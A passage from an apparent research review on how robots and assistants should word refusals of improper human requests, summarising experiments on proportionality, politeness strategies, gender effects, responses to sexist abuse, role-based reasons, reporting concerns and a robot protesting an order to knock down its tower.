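It is unknown whether assistants without bodies have the same effect. Jackson and Williams raised the question about Apple's Siri in 2019. A language-model assistant does not necessarily process an order in separate stages as DIARC does, so it may not have the same built-in fault. But it could still ask a user which of two colleagues a threatening message is for, which would imply that it is willing to send the message.

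### Whether the change lasts

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) cites the clarification experiments among its evidence for a broader claim, that robots' persuasive power has "the potential for long-term impact" on people's norms. Its own study measured opinions of an adviser rather than changes in norms. Participants read about a human or robot assistant who advises a repairman whether to divert a runaway mine train, then rated how blameworthy, trustworthy and likeable the adviser was.

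Participants in the clarification experiments gave their final ratings right after the exchange and about the same scene. A lasting change in their morals would have to appear later and in other situations. Researchers could question participants again after a few weeks, with no robot present, about a different act that breaks the same norm, such as a colleague damaging a borrowed camera. They would need to compare the answers with those of people who had heard the same wrongful order without the robot's question. If participants also treated other people's property with less care, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting change.

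Jackson and Williams listed much of this as unfinished work in 2019. They did not know whether the influence persists after people leave the room, how long it lasts, or whether it affects behaviour. Jackson left the same questions open in his thesis three years later, and no known experiment has answered them since.

Related work gives some reason to doubt that a single exchange would have a lasting effect. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies in which robots designed to influence people's actions succeeded for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. These studies concern people's actions and not their moral views, which may not change in the same way. People who work with the same robot every day might learn that its questions mean nothing, or they might gradually absorb its apparent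 indifference.

### Whether a robot's moral speech changes conduct

Jackson and Williams hoped that if a careless question can weaken a norm, a well-phrased refusal might strengthen one. They proposed studying replies such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", which ask for clarification while casting doubt on the order. This idea has little support so far. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, neither a rebuke nor a disapproving question changed how permissible participants judged the act to be. The results of the cash-box experiment are compatible with a strengthened norm but cannot confirm it.

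Later work has not filled this gap. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 online participants videos of a robot responding to improper requests, such as tampering with a colleague's payment. Participants rated how likely each response was to deal with the request effectively. These ratings are predictions about the person in the video, so they do not show whether the participants' own moral standards changed.

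In the largest direct test of whether a robot's moral speech improves people's conduct, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran three studies with 1,693 people. A robot gave participants moral advice just before they chose between acting honestly and cheating. The advice appealed to a moral rule, to the kind of person one wants to be, or to the duties of one's role. None of it reduced cheating compared with no advice, even when the researchers had introduced the robot as morally capable.

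Participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist perceived restrictions on one's freedom. The finding was unexpected, and because it is a correlation, it may have other causes. Still, it should worry designers who plan to make refusals more effective by making the robot seem more like a moral authority.

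Other studies have found effects on behaviour under narrower conditions. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice on charitable donations*, a robot encouraged university students to give their lottery tickets to a charity event. Students donated more when the advice was based on their role and relationships than when it was based on a moral rule. This shows that the framing of a robot's advice can affect donations, but not that either kind of advice increased them compared with no advice. Among students who received the rule-based advice, those who felt closer to others at their university donated less.

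*Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that participants were less likely to lie after a robot had looked at them in response to a previous lie. A look after a truthful answer made no difference. Because the robot used gaze and not speech, the result doesn't directly show how to word a refusal. But the look was closer in timing to a refusal than the advice in the cheating studies was, because the robot was reacting to something the person had just done. Perhaps people resist a robot that lectures them in advance and pay more attention to one that responds to a particular wrong. An experiment could test this by having a robot refuse a dishonest request and then giving the person a chance to cheat without its help.

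## Matching the wording to the seriousness of the request

Designers of robots that refuse commands have to choose how severe each refusal should sound. People may resent a lecture when they ask for a small favour against the rules, but if they propose a theft, they may mistake a gentle reply for reluctant agreement. Researchers on robot refusals usually recommend proportionality, meaning that the face threat of a refusal should rise with the seriousness of the norm violation. Three experiments on this idea show that people dislike harsh answers to minor requests and prefer clear refusals to vague ones. The experiments give less support to the claim that a serious request needs a harsh answer.

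### A hint and a wallet

Jackson and colleagues set their test in the Battleship lesson with Pepper. During the game, one student takes a phone call and leaves the room. The other then asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or whether a wallet belongs to the absent student and has any money in it. The researchers chose the hint as a mild violation. In earlier trials, people had disagreed widely about whether the robot giving a hint would be permissible, but they thought looking in the wallet was much worse.

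Pepper has two ways of replying. The mild one is a question that signals disapproval: "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" Unlike a clarification request, it does not seek information. The harsh one is a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each of the 58 participants watched both replies to both requests and rated each reply's harshness on a scale from "not enough" to "too much".

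| Request | Reply | How participants rated its harshness | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | 1.43 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | 2.65 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 2.96 |

All four results are what proportionality predicts, but the experiment gives strong evidence for only one, that a rebuke is too harsh for someone who wants a hint. Its evidence on how to answer someone who wants to look in a wallet is much weaker.

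The likeability ratings show a similar imbalance. On average, participants liked Pepper less after every exchange than before any request, but there was good evidence of a real drop only after the rebuke for the hint (Bayes factor 96). The mild reply to the wallet request made no meaningful difference. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards less face threat.

That advice is sensible if the aim is to keep the robot likeable, but the ratings do not clearly show that the mismatch caused the drop in likeability. Across the four exchanges, there was fairly good evidence that Pepper's reply affected likeability (9.45) and almost none that the student's request did (1.13). People may simply like a robot less when it tells someone off. Participants also noticed when Pepper was too soft. After it answered the wallet request with a question, they rated its politeness at 66.57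 on average, further from the ideal of 50 than before the request, although they did not seem to like it less.

The wording of Pepper's reply did not change how serious participants thought the request was or how permissible they thought it would be for Pepper to comply. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because neither reply implied any willingness to comply.

### Four ways of answering Riley

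Pepper's rebuke was both harsher and more direct than its question, since it stated the objection, which the student had to infer from the question. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) compared four replies, one for each strategy in politeness theory.

In the story, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with a robot that explains the steps, keeps the time and score, and can look up the codes they need to collect their pay. When Sam goes to the restroom, Riley asks the robot to do one of four improper things: reveal Sam's paycode, take five minutes off the pair's recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or, as a joke, pretend not to recognise Sam.

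| Wording | Strategy in politeness theory | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Bald on record | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." |
| Chummy | Positive politeness | It calls Riley "friend", guesses that Riley is impatient for Sam's return, and adds, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" |
| Formal and deferential | Negative politeness | It apologises and says it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things" |
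| Oblique | Off-record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." |

The 31 participants, recruited at an engineering university, played Riley themselves. They made the requests to a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, and heard all four replies to all four requests. Mott and colleagues published a replication in January 2026, in which 200 people watched short videos online. Each person saw four exchanges, which included each request and each wording once.

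The online participants rated the paycode request as the worst (6.52 on a scale from 1 to 7) and the prank as the mildest (3.57). They rated cheating on the time (5.18) and disparaging Sam (5.16) almost equally. Their average ratings of the replies, also from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Wording | Harshness | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
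| Chummy | 3.18 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Formal and deferential | 2.25 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Oblique | 3.13 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

Participants thought the formal reply was the most polite and the most appropriate. They also expected it to be about as effective as the blunt one, with odds of roughly nine to one that there was no difference. The chummy and oblique replies did worse on both measures, but even the oblique reply scored more than a point above the midpoint for appropriateness.

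The students who had played Riley agreed that the formal reply was best, rating its appropriateness at 5.85, compared with 5.11 for the blunt reply and 4.62 for each of the other two. They also found the blunt reply harsher than the online participants did, rating it 4.95 against 3.83. This hints that a rebuke may sound harsher to the person who receives it than to someone watching a video, though the two groups differed in other ways. Designers who test their wording only on onlookers could choose something too severe.

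### What people disliked about vague replies

Participants in both experiments found the oblique reply about as harsh as the friendly one, although politeness theory holds that it should be the gentlest because it hardly acknowledges the offence. Mott and colleagues suspect that a robot has trouble delivering such a reply lightly. Even with a Furhat, a robot with an unusually expressive face, the tone and timing may have made the reply sound passive-aggressive.

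The online participants could also write what else they would want to know before judging such a robot. Five of the 200 commented on its language without being asked. One complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no" and wondered how a teammate was supposed to tell which it meant. Another thought the robot knew the morally correct answers but did not want to work with it. A third, quoted in Mott's (2024) dissertation *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, found the chummy reply "sarcastic to some extent". Five people are too few to show what the rest thought, but the remark about yes and no is evidence of a weakness in the comparison.

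The blunt reply opens with "No", and the formal one states a rule that plainly covers the request, but neither the chummy nor the oblique reply refuses it. Participants may have rated those two lower for failing to refuse, regardless of tone. They did not particularly object to a robot hinting, since their ratings of how natural the replies sounded favour, by about four to one, the hypothesis that wording had no effect.

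The chummy sentence is also a poor example of friendliness. Positive politeness can be warm, as when the warehouse robot praises the idea of clearing the aisle before it declines. The robot in the experiments called Riley a friend and then accused Riley of trying to get the team into trouble. Neither experiment included a friendly reply with a clear "no", and both used only one sentence for each strategy. The results are therefore a good reason to avoid sarcasm and evasion, but not warmth.

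### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues drew a policy they call "bounded proportionality" from the student experiment. The robot matches the severity of its refusals to the seriousness of the request, but uses only direct or formal wordings, never chummy or oblique ones. In their version, it is blunt about violations with material consequences, such as tampering with pay, and formal and deferential about those with social consequences, such as mocking a colleague.

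There is strong evidence for staying direct, but the evidence for varying the severity comes mostly from the 31 students. They rated the blunt and formal replies to the paycode request almost equally appropriate, at 5.77 and 5.87. When Riley disparaged Sam, they rated the blunt reply 4.45 and the formal one 5.68, and the gap was similar for the prank. They also expected bluntness to work better against cheating on the time than against disparaging Sam, although they thought the two equally wrong. The kind of harm therefore seemed to matter as well as its degree.

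The online replication did not reproduce this pattern. The evidence that the best wording depended on the request was inconclusive for appropriateness, and for effectiveness the evidence was about eight to one against it. Mott and colleagues interpret this as a preference for bounded proportionality regardless of the violation. A simpler reading is that the formal reply was a good choice for every request, because it was the most appropriate overall and tied for the most effective. On these results, a designer who could use only one wording should use the formal one.

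Participants in both experiments also rated how proportionate the reply was to the request, on a scale from 1 (far more polite than the request deserved) through 4 (about right) to 7 (far more harsh). Mott and colleagues predicted that the most proportionate wording would depend on the violation, but neither experiment showed this interaction. The evidence against it was about ten to one among the students and more than twenty to one online. They suggest that the violations covered too narrow a range, since all four were just requests made to a robot. People might be more sensitive to the match between wording and offence if the offences ranged from a loud sneeze to a slap.

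Another possible explanation is that the scale hid the effect the researchers were looking for. Suppose people rate a reply by taking its harshness and subtracting the wrongness of the request. A blunter reply then raises the score by the same amount for every request, so there is no interaction, even though these people care only about how well the reply matches the request. The harshness scale in the Pepper experiment worked the same way. Its ratings also favoured no interaction, by about five to one, but Jackson and colleagues took them as support for proportionality. A fairer test would measure how far each rating lies from the ideal, in either direction.

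If the two influences add up, the online averages give a rough score for each combination. For the paycode request, the blunt reply would score about 3.2 and the formal one about 2.4, so both would be too polite. For the prank, the blunt reply would score about 4.3, a little too harsh, and the formal one about 3.4, a little too polite. On this measure the blunt reply comes closer to matching both requests, but people found the formal wording most appropriate. They seem to have accepted that a robot may be more polite than the offender deserves.

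### Mild without being indirect

The recommendation to err towards mildness appears to conflict with the later results, because Pepper's mild reply was an indirect question and the people who judged Riley's robot preferred direct replies.

Most of the conflict comes from treating mildness and indirectness as the same thing. The Pepper experiment included a mild hint and a harsh statement, but no refusal that was both mild and direct. The formal reply to Riley was both, since it was the gentlest of the four and people could still tell that the robot had refused. A designer can therefore follow the 2019 advice in tone and the 2024 and 2026 advice in content by refusing outright in polite language.

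However, the people who watched Pepper did not find its question too indirect. After it asked about the wallet, their ratings of its directness fell to 46.12, close to the ideal of 50, though Jackson and colleagues have doubts about that measure. It may also matter that Pepper's question mentioned the wallet, so the student knew what the objection was, whereas "What a thing to say" would fit almost any request. But if the student answers the question with "Yes, I'm sure," the robot still has to refuse.

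Likeability is also a narrow measure of the harm a mild reply can do. Mott reports a survey in which 40 people imagined their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of people and robots, and considered how a robot should respond when a teammate makes sexist remarks. Such remarks are not commands, but they pose the same problem of tone. Most respondents thought the purpose of a good response was to teach. One wrote that harsh criticism "is just going to end the conversation instead of getting at the why".

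They objected just as firmly to a robot that said it felt terrible about the remark. Several thought the apology shifted the blame from the speaker to the robot, and one man said the women on the team would take it to mean the insult was acceptable. People who object to a soft reply for these reasons may still like the robot just as much, which could be why the Pepper study found no penalty.

The formal reply to Riley also contained an apology, and people liked it best. The difference is probably in what the robot apologises for. "I'm sorry, I can't do that" expresses regret about disappointing someone, whereas "I feel terrible" implies that the robot should be sorry about the offence.

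### A hidden mug and a stolen wallet

Two requests in the warehouse show how a designer might use these findings. A worker tells the robot to hide the mug of a colleague, Dana, before she gets back from lunch. Later the worker tells it to take the cash from Dana's locker.

The mug is a minor matter, and the designer should first ask whether the robot needs to refuse at all. In the online experiment, the prank on Sam scored just below the midpoint for wrongness, and one participant was so annoyed by the robot's failure to recognise a joke that they would have looked for another job. If the robot does refuse, there are several ways it could do so:

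- "No, that is absolutely wrong" treats a joke as a crime, much like the rebuke for wanting a hint.
- "What a thing to ask!" leaves the worker unsure whether the robot will do it.
- "It is my duty to remind you that we do not hide mugs" has the form that people rated highest, but sounds pompous about a mug.
- "Sorry, I'd rather not hide Dana's things" is polite and clear, and it does not accuse anyone.

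The last is probably the best, though "I won't" would be safer than "I'd rather not", which the worker might take as an opening to persuade the robot. The designer would then settle on "Sorry, I won't hide Dana's things."

For the cash, the robot could say, "No. That money is Dana's, and taking it would be stealing." This is blunt, as bounded proportionality recommends for material harm, and gives the moral reason. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues found in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* that people chose a refusal with a moral reason in 258 of 291 cases, however serious the request was. The robot also condemns the theft without commenting on the worker's character. The formal version, "I'm sorry, but I can't take Dana's money, because that would be stealing", would also be reasonable, because the evidence does not clearly favour the blunt one. A designer worried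 about misheard orders might prefer the gentler wording.

Hanson and colleagues' videos show how a robot can vary the severity of a refusal while staying equally direct. In them, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. When the cup is empty, the robot says that this would be rude and "kind of wrong". When it holds water, the robot says that this would cause distress and be "wrong", and when it holds hot coffee, that it would cause harm and be "really wrong". Only the named harm and the strength of the condemnation change. The experiment compared kinds of reason, so nobody yet knows whether people think this wording matches the seriousness of each request.

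One participant in the online experiment thought a harsher reply would be fair if Riley had a history of such requests, and a gentler one if this was the first. By that reasoning, a worker who keeps asking the robot to hide Dana's mug deserves a firmer answer than one who asks once. The robot would need to remember who had asked for what, which relates to other participants' worries about its authority and what it might report.

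A person can also make a dangerous request without meaning harm. The supervisor who orders a pallet placed in front of the emergency exit may not know that the exit is there. Replying "Your request is unacceptable" would blame the supervisor for an honest mistake. "I can't put it there, because it would block the emergency exit" is just as firm about the danger. Riley always knew what the request was for, so these experiments cannot show how harsh a refusal people would accept towards someone who didn't know. A sensible rule is for the robot to refuse as firmly as the danger warrants and to base any blame on what it knows of the person's intentions.

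### The difficulty of calculating proportionality

A designer can work through two requests by hand, but a robot that meets new ones would have to do it automatically. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, wrote down a deliberately simple formula for scoring a possible reply:

value of a reply = moral value + social value

moral value = sum over listeners of ( |actual − believed| − |actual − conveyed| )

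social value = − sum over listeners of ( importance × face threat )

The listeners include the person who made the request. "Actual" is how serious the violation is, "believed" is how serious a listener thinks it is, and "conveyed" is how serious the reply makes it sound. A reply has moral value if it brings listeners' beliefs closer to the actual seriousness. "Importance" is how much the offender wants to look good in front of a particular listener, so an embarrassing reply does more harm in front of people whose opinion matters to the offender. Wen and Williams also offer a version with an extra penalty for misrepresenting the seriousness, which could be heavier for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.

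This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. Suppose one other person is present when the worker makes each request. On a seriousness scale from 0 to 10, hiding the mug is a 2, and one listener believes it is a 1 while the other believes it is a 2. Taking the cash is an 8, and the same listeners believe it is a 4 and a 7, respectively. The blunt reply conveys a seriousness of 8 and has a face threat of 4. The formal reply conveys a seriousness of 4 and has a face threat of 2. Importance is 0.5 for each listener.

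| Request | Reply | Moral value | Social value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Formal | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Mug | Blunt | −11 | −4 | −15 |
| Cash | Formal | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Cash | Blunt | 5 | −4 | 1 |

The robot would use the formal reply for the mug and the blunt one for the cash, as bounded proportionality recommends. But this result depends on how many units of embarrassment equal one unit of moral correction, which nobody has measured. If the worker cares much more about appearances, so that importance is 3 for both listeners, the totals for the cash become −15 for the formal reply and −19 for the blunt one. The robot would then use the formal reply for the theft as well, because of the worker's concern for appearances.

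A more basic problem is that the moral half of the formula assumes listeners come to believe what the reply conveys. In the Pepper experiment, participants judged the student's request equally serious whichever reply they heard. If that result holds generally, the wording has none of the moral value that the formula counts, and embarrassment is the only thing left to consider when choosing a reply.

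Wen and Williams proposed the formula mainly to show its limitations. It adds up the embarrassment over everyone present, as if each extra listener added the same amount. But going from two listeners to twelve surely increases the loss of face more than going from 102 to 112. The formula also leaves out the face that other people in the room can lose. Someone who has been breaking the same rule without knowing it may feel rebuked along with the offender.

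The victim's reaction is even harder to account for. Dana might be glad that the robot spoke up about her locker. But if a teammate insults her and the robot answers first, it takes away her chance to reply and may make her seem unable to.

The formula also counts all embarrassment as a loss. Wen and Williams note that a victim may be relieved to see the offender called out, that a harsh reply may be easier to remember, and that Confucian ethics treats a sense of shame as part of moral growth. Some people in Mott's survey accepted a disproportionately harsh reply when the offender was beyond teaching or when the reply protected someone's dignity. Adding a reward for shaming would be risky, though, because the robot might then look for chances to humiliate people in public.

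Finally, the program needs a figure for how serious the violation is, and people disagree about that. They disagreed even about whether Pepper could give a hint in a game of Battleship. Wen and Williams suggest asking communities which norms they follow before putting a robot to work there. That would help with differences between workplaces, but the robot would still have to choose one tone for two colleagues who disagree.

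## Allowing for who refuses and who is refused

People can take the same refusal differently depending on who the robot seems to be, whom it refuses and who is watching. Most of the research is about gender, which has smaller and less certain effects than matching the wording to the request. There is better evidence that people in several countries find a robot more credible when it answers sexist abuse with a reason than when it declines to respond. People also want information that the wording cannot convey, such as whether the robot will report their request.

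### The robot's gender and the requester's

Pepper, the robot in the 2019 Battleship experiment, has a feminine voice, a narrow waist and a skirt-like lower half. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, suspected that this had affected how people judged its refusals. They filmed the lesson again with a Nao, whose shape is less clearly gendered. Half the participants saw it as Bob, with a male voice and blue subtitles, and half as Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles. The student who asked for a hint, or asked the robot to look in the wallet, was either a man or a woman. As before, the robot replied with a disapproving question or a rebuke. The analysis covered 118 people in the United States, 54 women and 64 men, who each watched both replies to both requests.

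The researchers predicted that people would think less of a female robot for refusing, since many people expect women to be supportive and deferential. The results roughly supported this. The researchers also predicted that male participants would view the robot less favourably, which did not happen. They expected people to judge the robot more harshly when it refused a man, but found nearly the reverse, as participants thought it was too polite when it refused men.

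The effect of each factor on likeability depended on all the others, so the researchers analysed men's and women's ratings separately. Their comparisons of particular conditions did not confirm several of the patterns they describe.

| Who was judging | Apparent pattern | Did closer comparisons confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Liked the male robot more for refusing a man over the wallet than for refusing a woman | Yes |
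| Men | Liked the male robot more after a rebuke, and the female robot less | No |
| Women | Preferred a robot that refused someone of its own gender | No |
| Everyone | Found a robot of their own gender less harsh | No |
| Everyone | Found the robot less harsh when it refused a man over the wallet than when it refused a woman | Only with the less strict of two statistical corrections |

Chance could explain some of these patterns. With five factors and four ratings, the main analyses tested 112 possible effects involving gender. Even if gender made no difference, five or six of them would appear significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Jackson and colleagues report five, though they left out the simpler effects on likeability. Three of the five have p-values below 0.01, and chance alone would produce about one that low. So gender probably affected some of the ratings, but it is hard to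 say which patterns are real. Each combination of robot, requester and participant gender included only about 15 people, and no known study has repeated the experiment.

The gender effects were also fairly small. On a standard measure of effect size, the two gender patterns for perceived harshness came to 0.06 and 0.04, compared with 0.40 for the seriousness of the request and 0.20 for the wording of the reply.

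The experiment did replicate the main harshness result from 2019. Participants again found the rebuke too harsh for someone who wanted a hint. They also found the question not harsh enough for someone who wanted to look in the wallet, with much stronger evidence than in the Pepper experiment. This is the best support so far for the claim that a reply to a serious request can be too soft. But the soft reply was a question, so participants may have wanted a clear "no" more than a harsher tone.

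A smaller study suggests that gender might also affect how people respond to apologies, which are part of many polite refusals. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports that, among 40 participants, men preferred apologetic assistants with feminine voices to those with masculine voices. However, the assistants were apologising for mistakes, and people may react differently to an apology for refusing.

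Jackson and colleagues conclude that the robot should have been harsher towards men. The evidence is too weak to justify building that into a robot. The robot would have to guess each person's gender, and a male and a female worker who each asked it to take Dana's money would get different answers.

### Answering sexist abuse

Making female robots gentler in response to the 2020 results could reinforce the expectation behind those results. A UNESCO report, *I'd Blush if I Could*, had already criticised digital assistants with female voices for being docile and too tolerant of abuse. *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a female robot could stand up for itself without people thinking less of it.

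They recruited 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15. In the video, a Furhat robot called Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says it would especially like to work with girls. The young man insults it. In the version for older pupils, he tells the robot to shut up and says that girls belong in the kitchen. Sara then gives one of three replies, which for the older pupils were:

- "I won't respond to that", a reply that Apple's Siri gave to insults at the time;
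- "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots";
- "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

The young man mostly insults Sara rather than giving it a command, but declining to respond is much like an assistant flatly refusing a request it will not discuss. Girls gave Sara the lowest ratings for expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill when it declined to respond, and the highest when it gave a reason. Boys rated it about the same whatever it said. Girls who saw Sara return the insult became less interested in learning about robotics (from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4).

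Winkle, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, repeated the study with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants again found Sara more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond (Bayes factor 7.9). This time the result held for men as well as women, and the evidence was at least six to one against it depending on country or gender. The researchers write that giving a reason also made Sara more credible than returning the insult, but their test of that comparison was inconclusive.

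Two studies, one with children and one with adults, have therefore found the credibility result. In the Swedish school, boys who heard the reasoned reply also became slightly less inclined to think that girls find computer science harder, but the adults' views on gender hardly changed.

Country mattered more when participants chose how Sara should respond to such abuse. The options were to avoid the subject, return the attack, show empathy with an apology, or show empathy without one. Winkle and colleagues included the apology because researchers in Korea had recommended empathetic replies to abuse, and nearly all of those replies were apologetic.

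| Country | Empathy without an apology | Empathy with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 55% of men, 70% of women | 10% of men, no women |
| United States | 63% of men, 82% of women | 8% of men, no women |
| Japan | 43% of men, 57% of women | 29% of men, 24% of women |

Returning the attack was the second most popular choice in Sweden and the United States and the least popular in Japan. The evidence for a difference between countries came from the women. Among men, the evidence favored no difference by about 13 to one. The groups also differed in ways other than nationality. The Japanese participants were more often social scientists and watched Western actors with subtitles, while the Americans were more often engineers or computer scientists.

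Even so, the table gives reason not to apply North American advice everywhere. Some people in Japan might have disagreed with the respondents in Mott's survey who disliked a robot that "felt terrible" about a sexist remark. The list of options also left out the reasoned reply that had made Sara more credible, so nobody knows how many people in any country would have chosen it.

Sara was female in both studies, so they show that a female robot can gain credibility by challenging abuse, but not whether a male robot would have gained more by saying the same thing. They are therefore compatible with the 2020 finding that people may judge a female robot's refusals more severely. A designer who accepts that finding can still let a female robot challenge abuse, because in these studies the robot gained nothing by declining to respond.

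### Refusing as a subordinate, teacher, teammate or friend

A robot's job also gives it relationships with people, and it can mention these when it refuses. Wen, Han and Williams (2022), in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, drew on Confucian role ethics, which derives a person's duties from their relationships with others. They wrote a program in which each rule combines a circumstance, a relationship and an action. A rule for a robot teacher looks roughly like this:

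student is taking an exam ∧ robot is the student's teacher ⇒ robot must not give the student answers

When someone gives the robot a command, the program finds every rule that forbids the action and applies to both the circumstance and the relationship. It then inserts the details into a sentence template. The robot can refuse without giving a reason ("I cannot give you the answer"), or it can mention the circumstance, the role, or both.

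The researchers filmed one request for each role. In the versions that mention the role, the robot says it cannot do the task, names the relationship and adds a general rule.

| Robot's role | Request | Rule the robot cites | What raised trust in its reliability and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley to take out the trash | "a good subordinate should not give commands to their supervisor" | Mentioning the role |
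| Teacher | Give the answer to question 7 | "a good teacher should not give their student answers" | Mentioning the exam |
| Teammate | Bring Sam's toolbox | "a good teammate should not take away another teammate's toolbox" | Any reason |
| Friend | Make sure Alex doesn't find out about a meeting | "a good friend should not hide information from another friend" | Nothing clearly |

Each of the 120 participants watched four videos, which together included every role and every kind of refusal once. Overall, they trusted the robot's ability, reliability and ethics least when it gave no reason for refusing. They also thought it less intelligent in that case and were less sure that they understood its decisions.

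Wen and colleagues suggest that each successful reason supplied a fact participants were missing. Participants did not know the roles before watching, so learning that Riley was the supervisor explained why the robot couldn't give Riley a chore, while "I'm in the workplace" did not. In the exam room, they needed to know that the student was taking an exam. Wen and colleagues also considered whether people accept a robot that defers to its supervisor but resent one that uses its rank against a student. They rejected this explanation because participants had no objection when the robot teacher mentioned both its role and the exam.

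If that is right, the results show less about roles than the design suggests. A worker who already knows that Riley is the supervisor may gain nothing from being told. Each role was also paired with only one request, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of being a friend from the effect of being asked to deceive one.

Mentioning a role can also imply too much. Wen and colleagues point out that a robot that withholds exam answers "because you are my student" seems to suggest that it would give them to someone else's student. If the warehouse robot says it won't take Dana's money because Dana is its teammate, a listener might conclude that taking visitors' money is acceptable. "That would be stealing" avoids the problem because it applies to everyone.

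No known study has replicated these role results for refusals. Wen, Kim and colleagues later compared role-based and rule-based moral language in four experiments with 316 people, but the robots encouraged people to follow norms rather than refusing commands.

It also remains unclear whether a refusal offends people more when it comes from a robot in a junior role, as it seems to when it comes from a person in one. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Americans judged refusing a reasonable order to be worse in relationships where people expect more hierarchy, such as that of boss and employee. The paper proposes asking the same questions about AI systems that act as assistants, teachers or companions. If people hold machines to the same standard, they would object more to a robot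 refusing a reasonable order if it had been introduced as an assistant than if it had been introduced as a colleague.

### Authority, surveillance and reporting

Riley's robot gave out the codes for collecting pay, so it had some power over the people it refused. Many of the 200 online participants asked about that power in their written comments to Mott and colleagues.

Sixteen participants wondered whether the organisation had put the robot above its human teammates. One asked if it had any authority "like a manager or supervisor" beyond paying people and keeping score. Seventeen brought up the robot's ability to enforce its designers' norms, and about 15 asked about the values and possible biases of the people who made it. One wondered whether the robot was a man or a woman, and whether that affected its answers.

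About 20 participants worried about the data the robot collected and who would receive it. Some asked whether it would report Riley to a supervisor or tell Sam what had happened. One thought employees should get "ample warning" about who monitors the data. Another thought recording could help, because people who knew about it might stop making improper requests.

These answers show what people wonder about when invited to ask for more context, but not that authority or reporting changes how people take a refusal, because every participant saw the same robot and nobody learned what it would do with the information. An experiment could keep the refusal the same and vary whether the robot then says it has recorded the request, says it has kept no record, or doesn't mention a record.

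People probably react differently to a refusal when the robot has power over them. "Sorry, I won't hide Dana's things" is a mild reply from a robot that forgets the conversation, but it could sound like the start of a disciplinary case if the robot sends the manager a weekly summary. Mott and colleagues suggest that how proportionate a refusal is may depend on the robot's power over the offender as well as on its words. If so, a robot that can punish people may need gentler wording than one that can't.

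The worry about surveillance is also a reason not to make a robot firmer with repeat offenders, since the robot would have to recognise people and remember their requests. Mott and colleagues argue that the risks of these abilities may sometimes outweigh the benefits of responding to the violation. For a prank with a mug, a designer could reasonably have the robot decline politely and keep no record. If the employer requires the robot to report attempted theft, the workers should know that before anyone asks it to open Dana's locker.

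## When the person insists and the robot protests

Most people in the experiments so far only rated a robot's refusal. When a robot objects, its supervisor can also repeat the order, give a different one, or do the job by hand. In several laboratory experiments, between about a fifth and three fifths of the people in charge gave way when a robot protested, and many of the others hesitated. But the robots in these experiments mostly acted upset, so we can learn little from them about how well a calm explanation would work.

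### Ordering a robot to knock down a tower

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had students at Tufts University give spoken orders to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The room held three towers of aluminium cans, one red, one yellow and one blue. Before the task began, each student watched the Nao place the last can on the red tower, raise its arms in triumph and say it was very proud of its work. An experimenter then controlled the robot from outside the room.

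The written instructions told students to have the robot knock down at least one tower and said that the more cans fell, the better. They did not require the red tower to fall. The robot knocked down the other two without complaint, but its response to an order about the red one depended on how often the student had given it:

1. "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. "But I worked really hard on it!"
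3. "Please, no!", after which it knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made a sobbing noise.
4. It walked slowly to the tower with its head down and toppled it, sobbing again just before or after.

In the first experiment, ten students had the protesting robot and ten had one that obeyed every order. All ten students with the obedient robot knocked down the red tower, compared with six of those with the protesting robot. Eight students switched to another tower after the robot protested, although some came back to the red one later. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other to switch to. On a scale from 1 to 9, students' comfort with ordering the red tower's destruction averaged 5.0 with the protesting robot and 8.5 with the obedient one.

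The difference in comfort is clearer than the difference in the students' behavior. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043 for behavior, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same 20 students gives 0.087, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

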